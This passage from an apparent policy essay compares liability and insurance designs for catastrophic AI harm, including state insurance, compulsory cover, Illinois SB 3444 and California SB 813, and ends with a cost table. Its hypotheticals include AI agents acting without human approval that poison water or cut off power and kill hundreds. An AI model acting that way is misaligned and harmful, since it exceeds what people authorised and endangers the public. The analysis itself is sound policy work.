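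The comparison with nuclear power makes AI insurers look somewhat better equipped than they are, because nuclear inspectors know what a well-run reactor looks like and the government licenses every plant. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cautions that insurers can supervise an industry only for harms that tort law makes it pay for, so they do little about harm that victims can't trace to a particular company.

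### The state as insurer of the rest

Trout proposes a government program to cover disaster losses beyond what private insurers would cover. Developers would have to join once their models passed a threshold of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of their algorithms. The state would compensate victims, and developers would pay for the coverage through a fee on training runs, which Trout prefers to punitive damages.

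An agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate how likely each one was. The experts would include the developers, who know the most about their own models but gain from understating the risk. To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents as a group predicted.

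Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a disaster is above one in 10,000. If 40 percent answer yes but respondents predicted, on average, that only 20 percent would, those who said yes earn a bonus. Those who said no earn less, because "no" was less common than predicted. Trout would also exclude a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, fine companies that collude, and make sure most respondents were independent experts.

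The method rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy, so if they share a mistaken belief, the fee will be wrong, and there may be no disasters to reveal the mistake. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. In the nuclear scheme, the government based its fee on a plant's maximum power output rather than its safety, so an owner who ran a plant more carefully paid no less.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* likewise argues that a well-designed government program could work like a tax on the harm developers would otherwise leave others to bear, while a poorly designed one would encourage recklessness. Trout concedes that the program can't compensate anyone for human extinction. The fee could still discourage developers from taking that risk.

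### Insurance that grows with the danger

Weil would also require insurance, but without a cap on liability. The minimum cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A legislature might, for example, require $100 million of cover for a model that only drafts letters and $25 billion for one that evaluators found could attack a power grid. A developer that couldn't buy the cover couldn't legally proceed, so if insurers refused to sell it, the effect would be like being denied a license.

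If required insurance rises with a model's capability, a cheap model that can attack a power grid would need as much cover as an expensive one that can do the same. A threshold based on computing power could miss the cheap model. But capability has to be measured by tests, which would give developers a reason to make their models look less capable during evaluation.

Compulsory insurance would supplement Weil's punitive damages in three ways. It would raise the sum a court could collect after a near miss, and so the size of the disaster the awards could charge for. It would make developers pay each year, before any accident. And if the policy covered punitive damages, the premium would have to include the chance of a huge award after a small accident, so developers would also pay in advance for part of the uninsurable risk.

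That last effect would require a change in the law in some states. California and New York generally don't let insurers cover punitive damages, because the company being punished is supposed to pay. This objection is weaker for the punitive damages Weil proposes, which are meant to price a risk, but a judge would still need a statute that distinguished them from ordinary punitive damages.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Politico that compulsory insurance would be "a decent step" because insurers would then have to work out how large the risks are. But the requirement would amount to a ban if no insurer sold the cover, and insurers have so far shown more interest in avoiding these risks than in measuring them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

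### Illinois's liability shield

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois's SB 3444 in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as the bill is titled, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harm". That means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled in one of two ways:

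- someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person had done it.

To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a test report at release. It could skip both documents for a model that it didn't expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

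The bill requires a summary of the developer's tests but sets no minimum standard for them. A developer could write a lax protocol, follow it, and be protected even if a jury would have found the protocol careless. The families in the water case would probably lose their claim against the developer, because thousands of people fell ill and the agent acted without anyone's approval. The hacking gang's victims would keep their claims, because people directed that attack and used no weapon on the list.

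The threshold would also work in the opposite direction from the ARCH Act's. A developer could be sued for negligence if a model acting on its own seriously injured 99 people and did little other damage, but could be immune if the model seriously injured 100. As the harm approached the threshold, the developer would have less financial reason to prevent it from growing.

In April, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill, and a company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this". Anthropic opposed it. Weil called it "very problematic" to remove the threat of liability. Cunningham himself told Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90 percent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability.

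OpenAI changed its position the following month. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony that the company did not support the shield and had said nothing about it when it backed the rest of the bill. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier statement, since the shield is the bill's main provision. Bullock had called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

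SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and it will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January. Lawmakers instead passed a bill requiring annual independent audits of large developers. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reported that AI companies supported it.

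### Private overseers

Ball would ask developers for more than published documents. Under his plan, the government would authorize private bodies to check whether a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from tort suits over users' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, under government supervision. Ball would have them oversee the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because individual models change too quickly.

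The protection is valuable to developers only if they would otherwise lose suits over misuse. Courts might dismiss many of those suits anyway, as they dismissed the suit over the fertilizer used in the World Trade Center bomb, and then few developers would accept outside inspection to avoid them. A strict liability law that covered misuse would make joining much more attractive. But the private bodies would need developers as customers, so each would be tempted to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on the government identifying a lenient body before a disaster happens.

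California's SB 813 began as a bill of this kind. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organization where Ball has been a fellow. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version made certification by a private body a defense to suits over injury or property damage. In a later version, certification only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could rebut. The legislature then removed the presumption too.

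The California law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors but no shield from liability. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the defendant's audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favor.

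This probably changes little, because a developer accused of negligence could already tell a jury that outside experts had checked its work. Under a strict liability statute, an audit wouldn't help the developer avoid paying compensation, but might help it avoid punitive damages.

### A $50 billion disaster under each design

Suppose an AI agent acting on its own cuts off power and water in several states, killing 400 people and causing $50 billion of damage. The developer has $5 billion of its own and a $10 billion insurance policy, unless the law requires more coverage. The chance of the disaster was one in 1,000 a year, so the expected harm was $50 million a year. A developer that expected to pay that much would have the full incentive to prevent it.

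The table assumes that insurers and the state price the risk correctly, that victims can prove causation but not carelessness, and that the developer wasn't reckless. The five developers in the nuclear design each carry the same risk. The table uses invented figures of $30 billion for Trout's cap and $25 billion for Weil's compulsory cover, and insurers would have to pool their money to provide either amount.

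| Design | Who pays | Left unpaid | Developer's expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited strict liability (ARCH Act) | Developer $5 billion, insurer $10 billion | $35 billion | $15 million |
| Nuclear model with today's nuclear sums | Insurer $0.5 billion, five developers $3.1 billion each | $34 billion, unless Congress pays | $3.6 million for its own disasters |
| Trout's cap with state insurance | Insurers $30 billion, state $20 billion | Nothing | $50 million in premiums and fees |
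| Weil's compulsory insurance | Developer $5 billion, insurers $25 billion | $20 billion | $30 million, or $50 million with punitive damages |
| Illinois SB 3444, conditions met | Nobody under the bill | $50 billion | Nothing |
| Ball's plan | Nobody, because carelessness is unproven | $50 billion | Depends on the chance of losing a negligence suit |
| California SB 813 | Nobody, because carelessness is unproven | $50 billion | As under Ball's plan |

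Under the nuclear model, a developer would also expect to pay $12.4 million a year toward the other four companies' disasters, but making its own model safer wouldn't reduce that bill. In Weil's row, the developer would have to pay punitive damages for the $20 billion that nobody could collect, which comes to $20 million a year on average. If it had a 1 percent chance of a near miss each year, the award after a near miss would have to be $2 billion, which it could pay.

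The results would change if criminals had directed the attack. Ball's plan would then protect a certified developer even if victims could prove it had been careless, but SB 3444 would not. If the criminals had used the model to make a biological weapon, both could protect the developer.

Trout's design leaves nothing unpaid and gives the developer the full incentive, but only if the insurers and experts judge the risk correctly. If they underestimate it tenfold, the developer would pay $5 million a year. Under the ARCH Act, if insurers made the same mistake, the developer would expect to pay $6 million, because $5 billion of its own money would still be at stake. If instead the developer underestimated the risk tenfold and the insurers were right, it would still pay $50 million under Trout's design but would expect to pay only $10.5 million under the ARCH Act. Trout is betting that insurers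 and surveyed experts will judge the danger better than the companies building the models, though neither group has a track record yet.
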